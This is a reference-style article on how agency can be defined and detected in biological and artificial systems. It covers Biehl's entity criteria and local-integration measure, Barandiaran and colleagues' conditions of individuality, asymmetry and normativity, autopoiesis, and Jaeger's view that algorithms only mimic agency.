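# Criteria for identifying agency in artificial and biological systems

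## What it means to detect an agent

In philosophy, theoretical biology and computer science, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to. Humans are the undisputed case. Many researchers also count bacteria as agents, but others object that a bacterium has no internal representation of its surroundings. Researchers also disagree about companies and nation states. Detecting an agent means finding out whether a system is an agent or contains one, rather than simply trusting an observer's impression.

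Physics alone does not settle what counts as an agent. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, compares a volume of space that contains a person with one that does not. The same laws hold in both and, leaving chance aside, fix everything that happens, including what the person does. Yet the two volumes differ. For example, the one with the person in it is usually far more dangerous. Anyone who proposes a test for agency has to state what the difference is.

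*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) collected several definitions of agency, many from the 1990s, when researchers had begun to build robots to study behaviour. One well-known textbook defines an agent as anything one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. The biologist Stuart Kauffman also required that the system act on its own behalf. Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that the definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, in line with certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They meant this as a description nobody would object to, and Biehl later took it as the field's rough consensus. Biehl similarly defines an agent as an entity within a larger system that perceives, acts and pursues goals. An entity is anything one can pick out as one thing within a larger system, whether or not it is an agent.

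People can agree on that sentence and still disagree about cases, because each phrase needs its own test. Applying "a system" requires deciding where the candidate agent stops. A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them, and nothing in the objects separates them from the rest of the office. The boundary must also leave something outside, since an entity that took up the whole universe would have no environment to act on. "Doing something by itself" requires a way to distinguish action from mere movement, such as the sun rising. "In line with goals or norms" requires a way to distinguish success from failure, so failure must be possible, as it is when an animal looks for food but not when a planet follows the laws of nature. The consensus sentence does not mention perception, but Biehl adds it because so many earlier definitions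 require it.

Barandiaran and colleagues turn the phrases into three conditions that a living cell can meet, while other authors turn them into quite different tests. Barandiaran and colleagues complain that most of the older definitions use words such as "action" and "goal" without defining them. Such definitions are inadequate for detecting agents, because if we have to know whether a thing acts before calling it an agent, we cannot then explain action as whatever agents do.

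### Seven standing examples

A few cases help to compare criteria. A falling stone is clearly not an agent, because gravity and air resistance account for all of its motion. A thermostat senses a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off to keep it near a target, but a person set that target. A bacterium swims towards food by changing how often its flagella, the rotating filaments that drive it, switch direction. A soap bubble has a clear boundary and holds together for a while. Biehl uses it as an example of an entity that is not an agent. Each part of a bubble makes the other parts more likely to be there, as in an organism, but this is evidently not enough for agency.

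Two further examples are a neural network that has learned to win a game such as chess and a lookup table that reproduces its play. The network's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which its outputs depend on its past inputs and outputs. The table lists every possible history of play with the network's next move, or the odds of each move if the policy is random. Such a table would be far too large to build, since histories of fifty steps need about 10^50 rows even with only ten possible observations at each step. But it would play exactly as the network does, and its only internal process would be finding the right row. No criterion that considers only behaviour can distinguish the two.

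The glider comes from a toy universe, the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, that is, a grid of cells that all change state at the same instants and by the same rule, each cell's next state depending only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Here a cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Start with the five live cells on the left, with dead cells all round them, and apply the rule four times:

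```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

A glider in Conway's Game of Life has five live cells. At each step, two live cells die and two dead ones come to life. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. After eight steps the glider occupies none of its original cells, but people still call it the same glider.

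The Game of Life's rule does not refer to gliders or motion. Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, treats the glider as a toy model of a minimal persistent individual. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* separates the disturbances that destroy a glider from those it survives, and uses its reactions to the survivable ones to describe what it could "know" of its surroundings. Biehl, in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, considers gliders and similar patterns the closest known analogue, within exactly specified systems, to organisms and technological artefacts, though few people would say that a glider wants anything. Such patterns can move, grow, replicate, appear and break up, but he knows of none that does all of this at once, and he thinks mathematics still lacks a proper account of them.

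### Definitions, criteria and methods

Gliders also illustrate the difference between a definition, a criterion and a detection method, which discussions of agency often conflate. A definition states what something is. A criterion is a condition to check. A detection method applies a criterion to a system's design, or to data about the system, and returns a yes-or-no answer or a degree. One might define a glider as a pattern that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. One criterion is that a pattern matches any of the sixteen arrangements Beer lists. These cover the glider's two shapes and their mirror images, each in four orientations, and every arrangement has five live cells and seventeen dead ones. A detection method is to scan the grid for matches.

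Even here the three can come apart. Suppose one fills a grid at random, making each cell live with probability p. Beer calculates that gliders will turn up by pure chance with density

16 p⁵ (1 − p)¹⁷,

which is greatest when p is 5/22, or about 0.23. Almost all of these chance gliders perish at the very next step, because the cells around them interfere. A scan of a single snapshot reports every one of them. If the definition was about patterns that travel, most of the reports are wrong, although the scan did its job perfectly. The remedy is a further criterion for persistence. Beer counts a glider at one step as the same as a glider at the next if the later one lies wholly within the region that the earlier one could have influenced.

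Barandiaran and colleagues consider their three conditions for agency good enough for judging cases but not a proper definition, which they think must specify the kind of organisation that produces the features those conditions describe. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) distinguishes the criteria for identifying an agent from the means of determining whether anything satisfies them. A criterion can be sound even when there is no reliable way to check it. Barandiaran and colleagues compare someone who falls off a cliff with someone who dives from it. Only the diver acts, but apart from a split second at the edge, the two descents are nearly the same physical event. A statistical measure of who influences what would probably miss the difference unless it had a large sample of almost identical jumps.

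Criteria also differ in what we can infer from them. A condition is necessary if every agent meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is an agent. In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, Christopher Langton warns against confusing the two when defining life. Dictionaries list metabolism, growth, reproduction and response to stimuli as features of life. Langton points out that a machine with all of these would not necessarily be alive, just as ravens are black but a black object need not be a raven.

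A necessary condition for agency should be used only to rule systems out, since a system that meets it may still not be an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes one for this purpose. An agent must process information in a way that changes the input in kind, so that nobody could recover the input from the output. The way it changes the input must also be adaptable over time. A simple thermostat seems to fail because, although it irreversibly turns a range of temperatures into one of two signals, it always does so in the same way.

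A false positive is a non-agent that a method counts as an agent, and a false negative is an agent that it misses. Treating a necessary condition for agency as sufficient produces false positives, while treating a sufficient condition as necessary produces false negatives. For example, Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so on their view a biologist who tested only for metabolism would miss any agent that lacked it. A method can trivially avoid false negatives by counting everything as an agent, or false positives by counting nothing as one.

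Keeping both errors low is hard, and existing definitions balance them very differently. A thermostat meets the textbook definition of an agent but fails the minimum requirements in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025). These are a measurable and lasting effect on the environment, the pursuit of objectives through planning over several steps, and a representation of the environment's state that the system keeps up to date. The requirements exclude purely reactive systems, as intended, but they also exclude bacteria, which do not plan in any ordinary sense and which Barandiaran and colleagues consider a clear case of agency. Some of this disagreement may be about which kind of agency is meant, since, as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes, the conditions used in AI are considerably looser than those for human beings.

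Whether losing the bacterium counts as an error depends on what one already took to be an agent. Biehl considers two tests that might avoid this dependence. If chemists could model beakers of suitable chemicals exactly, a formal definition of agents would gain empirical support by reliably predicting the conditions under which something like a bacterium emerges. Alternatively, the definition might predict which simulated worlds contain things that researchers find convincing as agents. He expects neither soon. Both tests also need agents that people already recognise, which is awkward if the method is meant for unfamiliar ones.

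### Agents as they could be

Biologists faced the same difficulty first. In *Artificial Life*, Langton noted that all known life shares one chemistry and one line of descent, so nobody can tell which of its features any living thing must have and which are universal on Earth only through historical accident. Because we are unlikely to encounter alien organisms soon, he proposed making other examples, in computers and other media, to place life as we know it within the larger domain of "life-as-it-could-be". He made this the aim of artificial life, a field that held its first workshop at Los Alamos in 1987.

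Langton could cite an encouraging precedent in the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had designed a machine that builds a copy of itself, as a pattern in a cellular automaton with 29 states per cell. Von Neumann found that any such machine must use its own description in two ways, once as instructions to carry out and once as passive text to copy into the offspring. DNA, Langton notes, turned out to work in both ways. Von Neumann had therefore learned something true of actual reproducers by studying a merely possible one. He was more guarded himself, writing that treating the parts as abstract throws out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half, which is how real matter could make up such parts.

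Biehl extends the programme from life to agents, to study "agents as they could be". He works with finite multivariate Markov chains, which are systems of many variables that change in steps, where each state depends only on the previous one, possibly with some randomness. The Game of Life is an example. He deliberately does not assume that such systems contain anything like energy, and he would count it as a discovery if agents turned out to need it. He leaves open whether these systems can contain agents at all. He also requires that a definition of entities not exclude features that some agent is known to have.

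A detection method could be required to work for every agent that could exist, or only for those that do. The narrower requirement is easier to test because existing agents are available for checking. It also allows the method to use natural principles, meaning regularities that hold of agents because of physics, metabolism or natural selection. For example, all known organisms take in energy to keep themselves going, and a method could search for that. But such a method might miss built agents, those that exist because someone designed or trained them, since they need not share what evolution gave to organisms. Langton at first saw a deep difference between assembled things, which get their purpose from their maker, and things that grow and divide, which have their own. He then argued that people could assemble machines that go on to reproduce and evolve, and that these machines would acquire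 purposes of their own in doing so. If he is right, the fact that something was built does not show that it isn't an agent.

Generality also has drawbacks. In *Hybrid Life*, Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022) worry that researchers who abstract away from all materials may discard properties that turn out to be necessary, while those who start from particular chemicals may mistake local detail for the building blocks of life. They add that without further constraints, everything might count as a system under the free energy principle, a very general theory.

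The two answers also differ in how well they can be checked. If a method is meant to detect the agents that exist, one can count its errors so far, but people keep building new kinds of thing, and a method that did well on every agent known today could fail on the next one without warning. A claim to detect every possible agent has to rest on an argument about what agency requires, because nobody can draw a sample of all possible agents.

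## The requirement that no possible agent be ruled out

One such argument is Biehl's non-preclusion argument, which he applies to entities rather than directly to agents. He defines agents as a kind of entity, so anyone searching a system for agents must first decide which of its parts are entities. If this step leaves out an agent, no later test for perception or goals can identify it.

The argument's two premises are that all agents are entities, which is true by definition, and that some agents have a certain feature. Suppose someone defines entities in a way that makes this feature impossible. Then the agents that have it are not entities, which contradicts the first premise, so we must reject the definition. For example, if some agent is green, we can't define entities so that all of them are blue.

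If some agents are green, a definition of entities must allow for green entities, but it need not make every entity green. Agents differ so much that if an entity needed every feature that some agent has, there would be few entities and perhaps none. A definition can meet the requirement and still fail to recognise agents, because Biehl turns each feature into a formal condition that a single entity with the feature can satisfy. A definition that admitted green stones but excluded green agents would therefore pass.

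### Three features of a glider

A glider has several cells and lasts for many steps, so an entity must be able to have parts in both space and time. Biehl calls this compositionality. This requirement is hard to dispute, since every organism has parts and persists for a while.

A glider also stays the same glider while it changes the cells it occupies. Biehl calls this degree of freedom traversal, a degree of freedom being one of the separate quantities that make up a system's state. A block, a two-by-two square of live cells, does not do this, since it stays where it is unless something disturbs it. To show why the feature matters for organisms, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, imagine a very accurate simulation of the whole biosphere. If the simulation follows particles, we could mark every particle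 in a bacterium, but metabolism would gradually scatter them and replace them with others. If it instead records what is happening at each point in space, we could mark the region the bacterium occupies, but the bacterium would swim out of it.

Finally, a glider occurs in some histories of the grid (complete records of every cell at every step) and not in others, depending on which cells are live at the start. Biehl calls this counterfactual variation. The evidence that organisms have it is less direct, because nobody can observe a history that did not happen. Biehl relies on the symmetry of physical laws, arguing that if two identical aquariums each hold a different fish, either fish could have been in the other's place. Biehl and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that our biosphere has other possible histories with organisms in them. But denying it would mean holding that no organism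 could ever have been anywhere else, which is much harder to believe.

Few people consider gliders agents, so a glider alone could not support the premise that some agents have these features. That premise depends on organisms. The glider makes the features easy to see because we know its rules exactly.

### Patterns instead of variables

The three features rule out a common way to represent agents, the perception-action loop, in which one fixed set of variables stands for the agent and the remaining variables stand for its environment. In a cellular automaton, each variable is the state of one cell at one step. A fixed set of these variables can capture the first two features. To follow a particular glider, we can choose the cells it occupies at step 0, at step 1, and so on along its path. This set has parts in space and time, and it includes different cells at different steps.

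However, the same set exists in every history. If all the cells are dead at the start, the variables are still there, so the supposed entity exists even though there is no glider. If a glider starts somewhere else, the set misses it. Biehl concludes that a general definition cannot identify entities with sets of variables. Biehl and colleagues make the same objection to a method by David Krakauer and others, which determines at each step whether each variable belongs to the agent. The method can follow an organism that moves or replaces its matter, but its measures average over all histories, so it draws the same boundary in every history.

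A spatiotemporal pattern avoids this problem because it consists of particular states at particular places and times, and it occurs only in histories that match it there. The pattern of one glider's journey therefore occurs in some histories but not others. Two patterns can also differ while occupying the same cells. For example, two of the sixteen glider arrangements cover the same 22 cells and differ in the states of only two. Biehl proposes that every definition of entities should select some of the spatiotemporal patterns in a system.

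He still accepts the perception-action loop in some cases. Treating a set of variables as one thing does no harm if every combination of values they can take counts as an entity. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that we have already identified and whose behaviour we want to study, but not when we are searching a system that may contain no agents.

The question is then which patterns to select. The simplest answer is all of them, which would pass every non-preclusion test. Philosophers have a similar view of ordinary objects, that any collection of things makes up a further thing. But then half a glider and half a block on the far side of the grid would form an entity, and so would an animal's leg and part of a distant tree.

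A definition that admits almost nothing can also meet all three of Biehl's formal conditions. Suppose a definition admits only one entity, a pattern with one live cell at step 0 and two live cells, somewhere else, at step 1. This pattern has parts in space and time, changes the cells it occupies and occurs in some histories but not others, so the definition meets the conditions even though it excludes every glider and every organism. The conditions are therefore useful for finding faults in a definition that someone has other reasons to propose, but meeting them is very weak evidence that the definition is right.

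### Parts that make each other more probable

Biehl proposes that every part of an entity makes every other part more probable. Arms, for example, rarely occur without bodies. A monkey's leg greatly raises the probability that the rest of a monkey is nearby, but hardly affects the probability that a tree trunk is nearby. The same applies over time, since a monkey here now raises the probability that one will be nearby in a second.

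To make this exact, take a pattern x and divide it into blocks. Let p(x) be the probability that the whole pattern occurs and p(block) the probability that a given block occurs, whatever happens elsewhere. Biehl defines the specific local integration of x for this division as

log₂ [ p(x) / product of p(block) over all the blocks ].

If the blocks were independent, p(x) would equal the product, so the fraction would be 1 and its logarithm 0. A positive value means that the blocks occur together more often than they would if independent. Complete local integration is the smallest value across all divisions of the pattern into two or more blocks, and the pattern counts as an entity if this is positive. The value is in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

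If two binary variables are always equal and are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the pattern in which both are 1 has probability 1/2, and so does each 1 by itself. The pattern can be divided in only one way, so its complete local integration is log₂ [(1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2)] = log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the pattern is an entity. If the variables are instead independent, the pattern has probability 1/4, so its complete local integration is log₂ 1 = 0, and the pattern is not an entity.

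Three variables are enough to show why Biehl takes the minimum. Let A and B always be equal, and let C be independent of both. The pattern in which all three are 1 has probability 1/4.

| Division into blocks | Product of block probabilities | Specific local integration |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all separate | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 1 bit |
| A separate, B with C | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1 bit |
| B separate, A with C | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1 bit |
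| C separate, A with B | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 0 bits |

The minimum is 0, so A, B and C together are not an entity, although A and B alone are. Biehl mentions averaging over the divisions as an alternative. The average here is 0.75 bits, so a test that required only a positive average would count all three as one entity. The same test might count a monkey and a tree trunk as one entity.

The result also depends on how probable the different starting states are. Suppose that A and B are always 1, rather than just equal. Then every probability is 1 and the value is 0, so the pair is no longer an entity. By the same reasoning, a world with no randomness and only one possible starting state would contain no entities, whatever happened in it. Biehl's examples avoid this by making all starting states equally likely. It is much less clear which probabilities to use for the real universe.

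Biehl calculated the measure over three steps for a system of two independent bits that never change. This gives six variables and 728 possible patterns. Leaving aside single variables, 16 of the patterns are entities, each with a value of 1 bit. None of them includes both bits, as one would hope, since the bits are independent. But some are odd because they combine a bit's values at the first and third steps without the second, as if something had disappeared for a step and then come back. Biehl does not know whether this happens only because the system is so small.

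In another version, the pair of bits stays the same with probability 0.97 at each step and otherwise changes to one of the other three combinations. Some entities include both bits, some change which bits they occupy, and different histories contain entities in different places, so the measure meets all three conditions. The values range from 0.014 to 0.971 bits.

The noisy version also shows a possible difficulty. Each bit has only a 2% chance of changing at a given step, so the pattern in which a particular bit is 1 and then 0 has probability 0.01, against 0.25 if the two values were independent. Its complete local integration is about −4.6 bits, so the bit before the change does not form an entity with the bit after it. If an agent changed in a sufficiently improbable way, the measure might likewise fail to identify it as the same entity before and after the change. This is probably not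 a serious problem for animals, because even a very strange movement by a cat is far more likely to happen where there was a cat a moment earlier than where there wasn't.

*Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2017) gives the measure some further support. It arrives at the same patterns by looking for ways to divide a complete history into parts that are as independent as possible, instead of looking for parts that belong together. In the system of two unchanging bits, only two of the 203 possible divisions have a value of 0. One leaves the history whole, and the other, which is finer, separates the two bits into two blocks, both of which are entities. Biehl and colleagues prove more generally that if a division has no finer division with an equal or lower value, all of its blocks are entities, apart from single variables. They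 also prove that every entity is a block in some division of this kind. The theorem makes the measure look less arbitrary, though it can't show that these patterns are the ones we ought to call things.

The main practical problem is the amount of computation. A single pattern of ten variables can be divided in 115,975 ways, counting the one that leaves them all together, and this number grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Ten binary variables have 59,048 patterns to check. Three steps of the Game of Life on a seven-by-seven grid involve 147 variables.

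Biehl and colleagues hoped to use complete local integration to study collisions between gliders. When two gliders meet and one comes out, it may be a new glider, or one of the originals may have absorbed the other. Methods that examine one step at a time cannot settle this, because they do not identify which pattern at the next step continues an earlier one. Complete local integration could settle it in principle, because it evaluates a pattern's whole lifetime at once. But they lacked the computing power to try, so they drew the patterns for their example by hand and did not show that the measure gives a sensible answer for such collisions.

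Even with unlimited computing power, the measure would find many things that aren't agents. For example, it would pick out a soap bubble, because a whole bubble can last for minutes while half a bubble lasts for a split second. This is not a mistake if the aim is only to find entities.

### What "could be built" might mean

According to the non-preclusion argument, criteria for agency should not rule out a system for having a feature that some agent is known to have. The requirement that no possible agent be ruled out is stronger, and how much stronger depends on what "possible" means. The claim that an agent could be built can mean at least three things.

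A "possible" agent could mean one that people can build with existing means, such as a thermostat or a neural network trained to play chess. It could also mean one that the laws of physics allow. For example, nobody knows how to make a robot that mines its own ore and builds complete copies of itself, but organisms reproduce, so physics does not seem to forbid such a robot. In the broadest sense, an agent is possible if someone can define exactly a world that contains it, even if our universe could not. One example is a lookup table that reproduces a neural network's play. For games of a hundred steps, the table would need about 10^100 rows, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, but it can still be defined exactly.

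Biehl works with the broadest sense but considers only finite systems that change in steps. Biehl and colleagues similarly want any limits on agents to come from the chosen system, not from how we represent them.

A definition may include every possible agent in one sense of "possible" but not in another. If every agent that physics allows has to use energy, a definition that required energy use would miss none of them. But it would exclude any agent in the Game of Life, whose rules contain nothing like energy. The distinction is less clear for simulations, because the computer that runs the Game of Life does use energy. Whether that meets the requirement depends on whether we regard the computer as part of the agent.

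The broader senses also make it harder to establish that some agent has a given feature. We can point to an example if such an agent already exists, but if it is merely possible, we have to argue that the imagined thing would be an agent, which is often the point in dispute. For example, we can use the giant lookup table to reject definitions that require an internal process more complicated than finding a row, but only if the table is an agent.

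### Which agents to start from

Each argument needs at least one agent that people agree on. Biehl counts bacteria and all other organisms as agents, but he notes that someone who accepts only humans can follow much the same reasoning. This holds for the three features above, since humans have parts, replace their matter and could have been elsewhere.

Other features are more controversial. Biehl mentions that an axiom might settle whether entities can overlap, for example. If a company and its employees are all agents, or an animal and its cells are, then some agents overlap, and the non-preclusion argument rules out an axiom that forbids overlap. Someone who counts only whole human beings as agents could probably keep such an axiom. People who accept the argument can therefore draw different conclusions from it, because they start with different lists of agents.

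A longer list also cannot make a definition stricter. Biehl has not yet investigated birth, death, growth or replication. Each of these might show that some definition is too narrow, but none could show that a definition is too loose.

Biehl relies on the other conditions for agency to exclude soap bubbles, and he defines action and perception. Suppose that at some step in two possible histories, an entity occupies the same variables and has the same surroundings. If the entity differs between the histories at the next step, Biehl counts this as an action, because the surroundings don't determine the entity's next state. This definition is very permissive, and even a bit that never changes can count as acting, since it might be 0 or 1 in the same surroundings. In the noisy system, Biehl found an action that was due only to chance.

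He suggests that goal-directedness might solve the problem, since an agent's actions must suit what it perceives and random changes would not. But he does not define goal-directedness, so nobody can check whether it would exclude these cases. Without goal-directedness, his method produces a list of candidates that should include any agents.

Biehl proposes two empirical tests, one with beakers of chemicals and one with simulated worlds. Both would need a complete definition of agents and would check its predictions, so unlike the non-preclusion argument, they could expose false positives as well as false negatives. Success in the chemical test would directly support the definition only for agents that can arise from those chemicals. Anyone who considers humans the only agents would need an experiment that produced humans, which Biehl considers far less likely still.

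The simulation test could also cover worlds with different laws, and it may be the only check available for worlds very unlike ours. But researchers who failed to recognise an unfamiliar agent would count a correct prediction as a false positive.

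## Criteria taken from living organisms

Without a definition of goals, Biehl's method lists both soap bubbles and animals. Barandiaran and colleagues look for a definition in organisms, whose goals do not seem to depend on what anyone else wants from them. They consider each of their three conditions necessary for agency. They also consider the three together sufficient, because they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets them all but is not an agent.

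### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Individuality requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer. Robots usually fail this criterion because people decide what counts as one robot, based on whether its parts hold together and it does something they find useful. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent cannot owe its identity to an observer, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end. However, this argument shows only that some agents must distinguish themselves. If people do, a robot that relies on people to distinguish it could still be an agent.

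Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its activity, at least some of the time. One could test for this by asking what supplies the energy, but then a gliding bird would fail, since the wind carries it and the bird contributes only slight movements of its wings. Statistical measures of influence have trouble with the diver on the cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require something weaker than causing the whole event, namely that the system change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

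```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp    = H_T(S),   where p is part of Q
```

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. The equations for S and E treat the system and the environment alike. The asymmetry comes from the last line, in which the system's state changes some of the conditions, p, during a limited time T. For example, a diver standing on a cliff and the ground press on each other. By jumping, the diver goes from standing to free fall, and gravity then drives the motion. The same muscle movements a few metres inland would produce only a hop, so the result also depends on conditions the diver doesn't control.

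Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as one more variable. Two people could therefore model the same system differently and disagree about whether it meets the requirement.

Normativity requires the system to regulate its interactions by a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. The norm may come from other people, as social norms do, if the individual adopts it and is better off for meeting it and worse off for failing to.

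| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium climbing a sugar gradient | Yes, it makes and maintains itself | Yes, it changes how its flagella turn | Yes, the sugar keeps it going | Yes |
| Gliding bird | Yes | Yes, its wings alter how the wind carries it | Yes, if it is heading somewhere it needs to go | Yes |
| Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes, the body produces the movement | No | No |
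| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No, a person chose the target | No |

The conditions for agency apply to a particular interaction, so a detection method has to specify which interaction it tests. A person with Parkinson's disease is an agent, but her tremor is not one of her actions. An interaction that benefits a system is not necessarily that system's action either. When a cat moves her kitten closer to warm it, the kitten's needs determine whether the movement succeeds, but the mother performs it.

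The bacterium meets the criterion because swimming up the gradient brings it food, which keeps its swimming machinery working. A bacterium that swam towards a sugar regardless of whether it could digest it would be a less clear case. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify mechanisms, such as reflexes, that help an organism but work independently of the rest of it.

The paper does not discuss thermostats, but its definitions imply fairly clearly that a thermostat is not an agent. A thermostat arguably meets the asymmetry condition, since its switch changes how the heater affects the room. But it does not make or maintain itself, and it is no worse off if the room stays cold.

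### Self-production and closure of constraints

The bacterium's standard is supposed to come from the fact that it makes itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how it works in a free-living cell:

1. Metabolism, which enzymes drive, makes large molecules such as proteins and the lipids of the membrane.
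2. The chemical conditions inside the cell allow these molecules to fold and assemble into working parts, including new enzymes, membrane and transporters (proteins that carry substances across the membrane).
3. The membrane and transporters control what enters and leaves, which supplies the metabolism and keeps conditions inside the cell suitable for folding.

Closure of constraints is a more general version of the same idea. A constraint channels a process while staying much the same for as long as the process lasts. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction without being used up. But constraints eventually wear out and have to be replaced. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other for its production and helps to produce at least one other. A cell still needs materials and energy from outside, but it makes the structures that direct them.

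A candle flame shows why the definition's reference to constraints matters. The flame's heat melts wax, which rises up the wick, vaporises and burns, producing more heat. Each process would soon stop without the others, so the flame seems to meet the first half of Barandiaran and colleagues' final definition of an agent, which requires a network of processes that sustain each other. The second half requires the system to alter its interaction with the environment in a way that helps to maintain the system. Hot air rising from the flame draws in fresh oxygen, and whether this qualifies may again depend on the model. Closure of constraints is a clearer test, which the flame fails because it does not make the wick that channels its burning.

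Barandiaran and colleagues derive norms from the cell's need to keep making its parts. If it stops, it falls apart, so some conditions are good for it and others bad, whatever any observer thinks. One could accept this and still doubt that a cell that runs out of sugar has failed by a standard of its own, since a flame also ends when it runs out of wax, and nobody thinks it has failed. The best reply is probably that a cell, unlike a flame, regulates its activity in ways that tend to keep it from falling apart.

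### What this means for robots

Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue that in the simplest organisms, acting on the environment and constructing oneself are two aspects of one organisation and can be separated only conceptually. Such an organism senses and moves using the same kinds of metabolic processes that maintain it internally. The two aspects became easier to distinguish as some groups of organisms evolved larger bodies and came to depend on movement. These organisms developed a specialised system for sensing and moving that runs separately from metabolism, although metabolism still builds and maintains it.

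A robot is like an animal without a metabolism. It has sensors, motors and a controller that connects them, but people build and repair all three. A better controller would not change this, and neither would teaching the robot to find a charging point, since electricity powers its motors but does not replace them when they wear out.

Moreno and Etxeberria ask whether people could build an organisation like that of living organisms, and whether agency could instead rest on different principles. Barandiaran and colleagues think it could, because the processes that sustain each other could be patterns of neural activity, habits or social practices rather than chemical reactions. For example, a pattern of activity in a robot's controller might make the robot move in a certain way, and fade unless the robot keeps moving that way. The robot might then act to preserve a habit that its body does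 not need.

This criterion would allow for agents without metabolism, but it may be too broad. A programmer could probably write a few lines of code that produce a pattern that fades unless something feeds it, and few people would call the result an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues would also require the system to regulate its behaviour as a whole to protect the pattern, which is harder to achieve and to check.

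### Jaeger's argument that algorithms only mimic agency

Jaeger is much more pessimistic about artificial agents. He argues that algorithms can imitate agency but will not have it, because they differ from organisms in three ways.

His first premise is that organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, the most basic of which is to stay alive. People give an algorithm its instructions, its objective and the environment it runs in, so it acts only on their behalf, if it acts at all. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, similarly conclude that when machines appear to be agents, the agency belongs to the people who made them.

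But organisms did not choose their basic goals either. Natural selection gave hares a tendency to flee from foxes, and we still regard escape as the hare's own goal. So having a goal that came from outside cannot be enough to disqualify a machine. Jaeger could reply that the hare maintains itself now, whatever its history, but then the criterion is self-maintenance and the origin of the goal is irrelevant. He also accepts that algorithms can simulate self-production, as in von Neumann's cellular automaton or in systems whose operations rewrite the program's own rules. But he thinks such simulations must remain incomplete, based on mathematical arguments by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others.

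The second premise concerns embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its DNA specifies the enzymes that read the DNA, but those enzymes work only if they fold correctly, which depends on conditions throughout the cell that the DNA does not encode. Jaeger thinks that putting a program in a robot leaves the separation in place. It does in the sense that the program could still be copied into another robot, but while the program is steering this one, physical states of a chip control its wheels. The fact that something could change bodies does not by itself show that it cannot act with the body it has.

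Finally, Jaeger holds that organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and most problems are ill-defined. Algorithms, in his view, live in a small world of explicit, well-defined data and cannot go beyond the format that people gave them. But a bacterium's input also has a limited format. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a bacterium senses a sugar gradient only as a series of changes in the intensity of one variable, with no distances or directions. If a fixed kind of input puts a system in a small world, bacteria seem to live in one too, and if it doesn't, because the world behind the input is still uncertain, a robot with a camera may live in a large one. Jaeger could reply that living things can acquire new senses, but bacteria do this over generations, and he counts each individual bacterium as an agent.

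Even if all three premises are true, they only describe differences between organisms and algorithms. To conclude that algorithms are not agents, we must also assume that agents have to resemble organisms in these respects. Jaeger builds this assumption into his definition of what he calls natural agency, which he grounds in self-manufacture. Given that definition, the first premise alone implies that present algorithms lack natural agency. In his subtitle, Jaeger makes the stronger claim that artificial agents are not "proper agents" and won't be. That claim requires natural agency to be the only proper kind, which Barandiaran and colleagues deny.

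Some of Jaeger's claims do not depend on his definition of agency. He lists seven features of general intelligence and argues that algorithms can have only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. In his view, they cannot use common sense, deal with ambiguity, set their own goals or create new representations of what they know. Researchers can test at least the claims about common sense and ambiguity by observing how systems behave. A program that did well on such tests would count against the link he draws between self-manufacture and intelligence, though it still would not be an agent by his definition.

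### Separating agency from its neighbours

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also start from self-production but do not think it is enough for agency. They distinguish four conditions that other researchers often treat as the same, and propose measurable signs of each.

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short | Main proposed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes and maintains the constraints it needs to continue | A flame or vortex | Closure of the structures that link sensing to action |
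| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states that keep it viable | A machine whose goal someone assigned | Recovery from disturbances that threaten viability |
| Agency | Uses an internal structure of its own making to adjust its interactions before a future state arrives | Fixed feedback, as in a thermostat | Closure, mutual dependence of sensing and action, and anticipation |
| Open-endedness | Changes which variables and actions matter to it | Tuning parameters within a fixed set of options | New, reproducible links between sensing and action that preserve viability, and continuing novelty |

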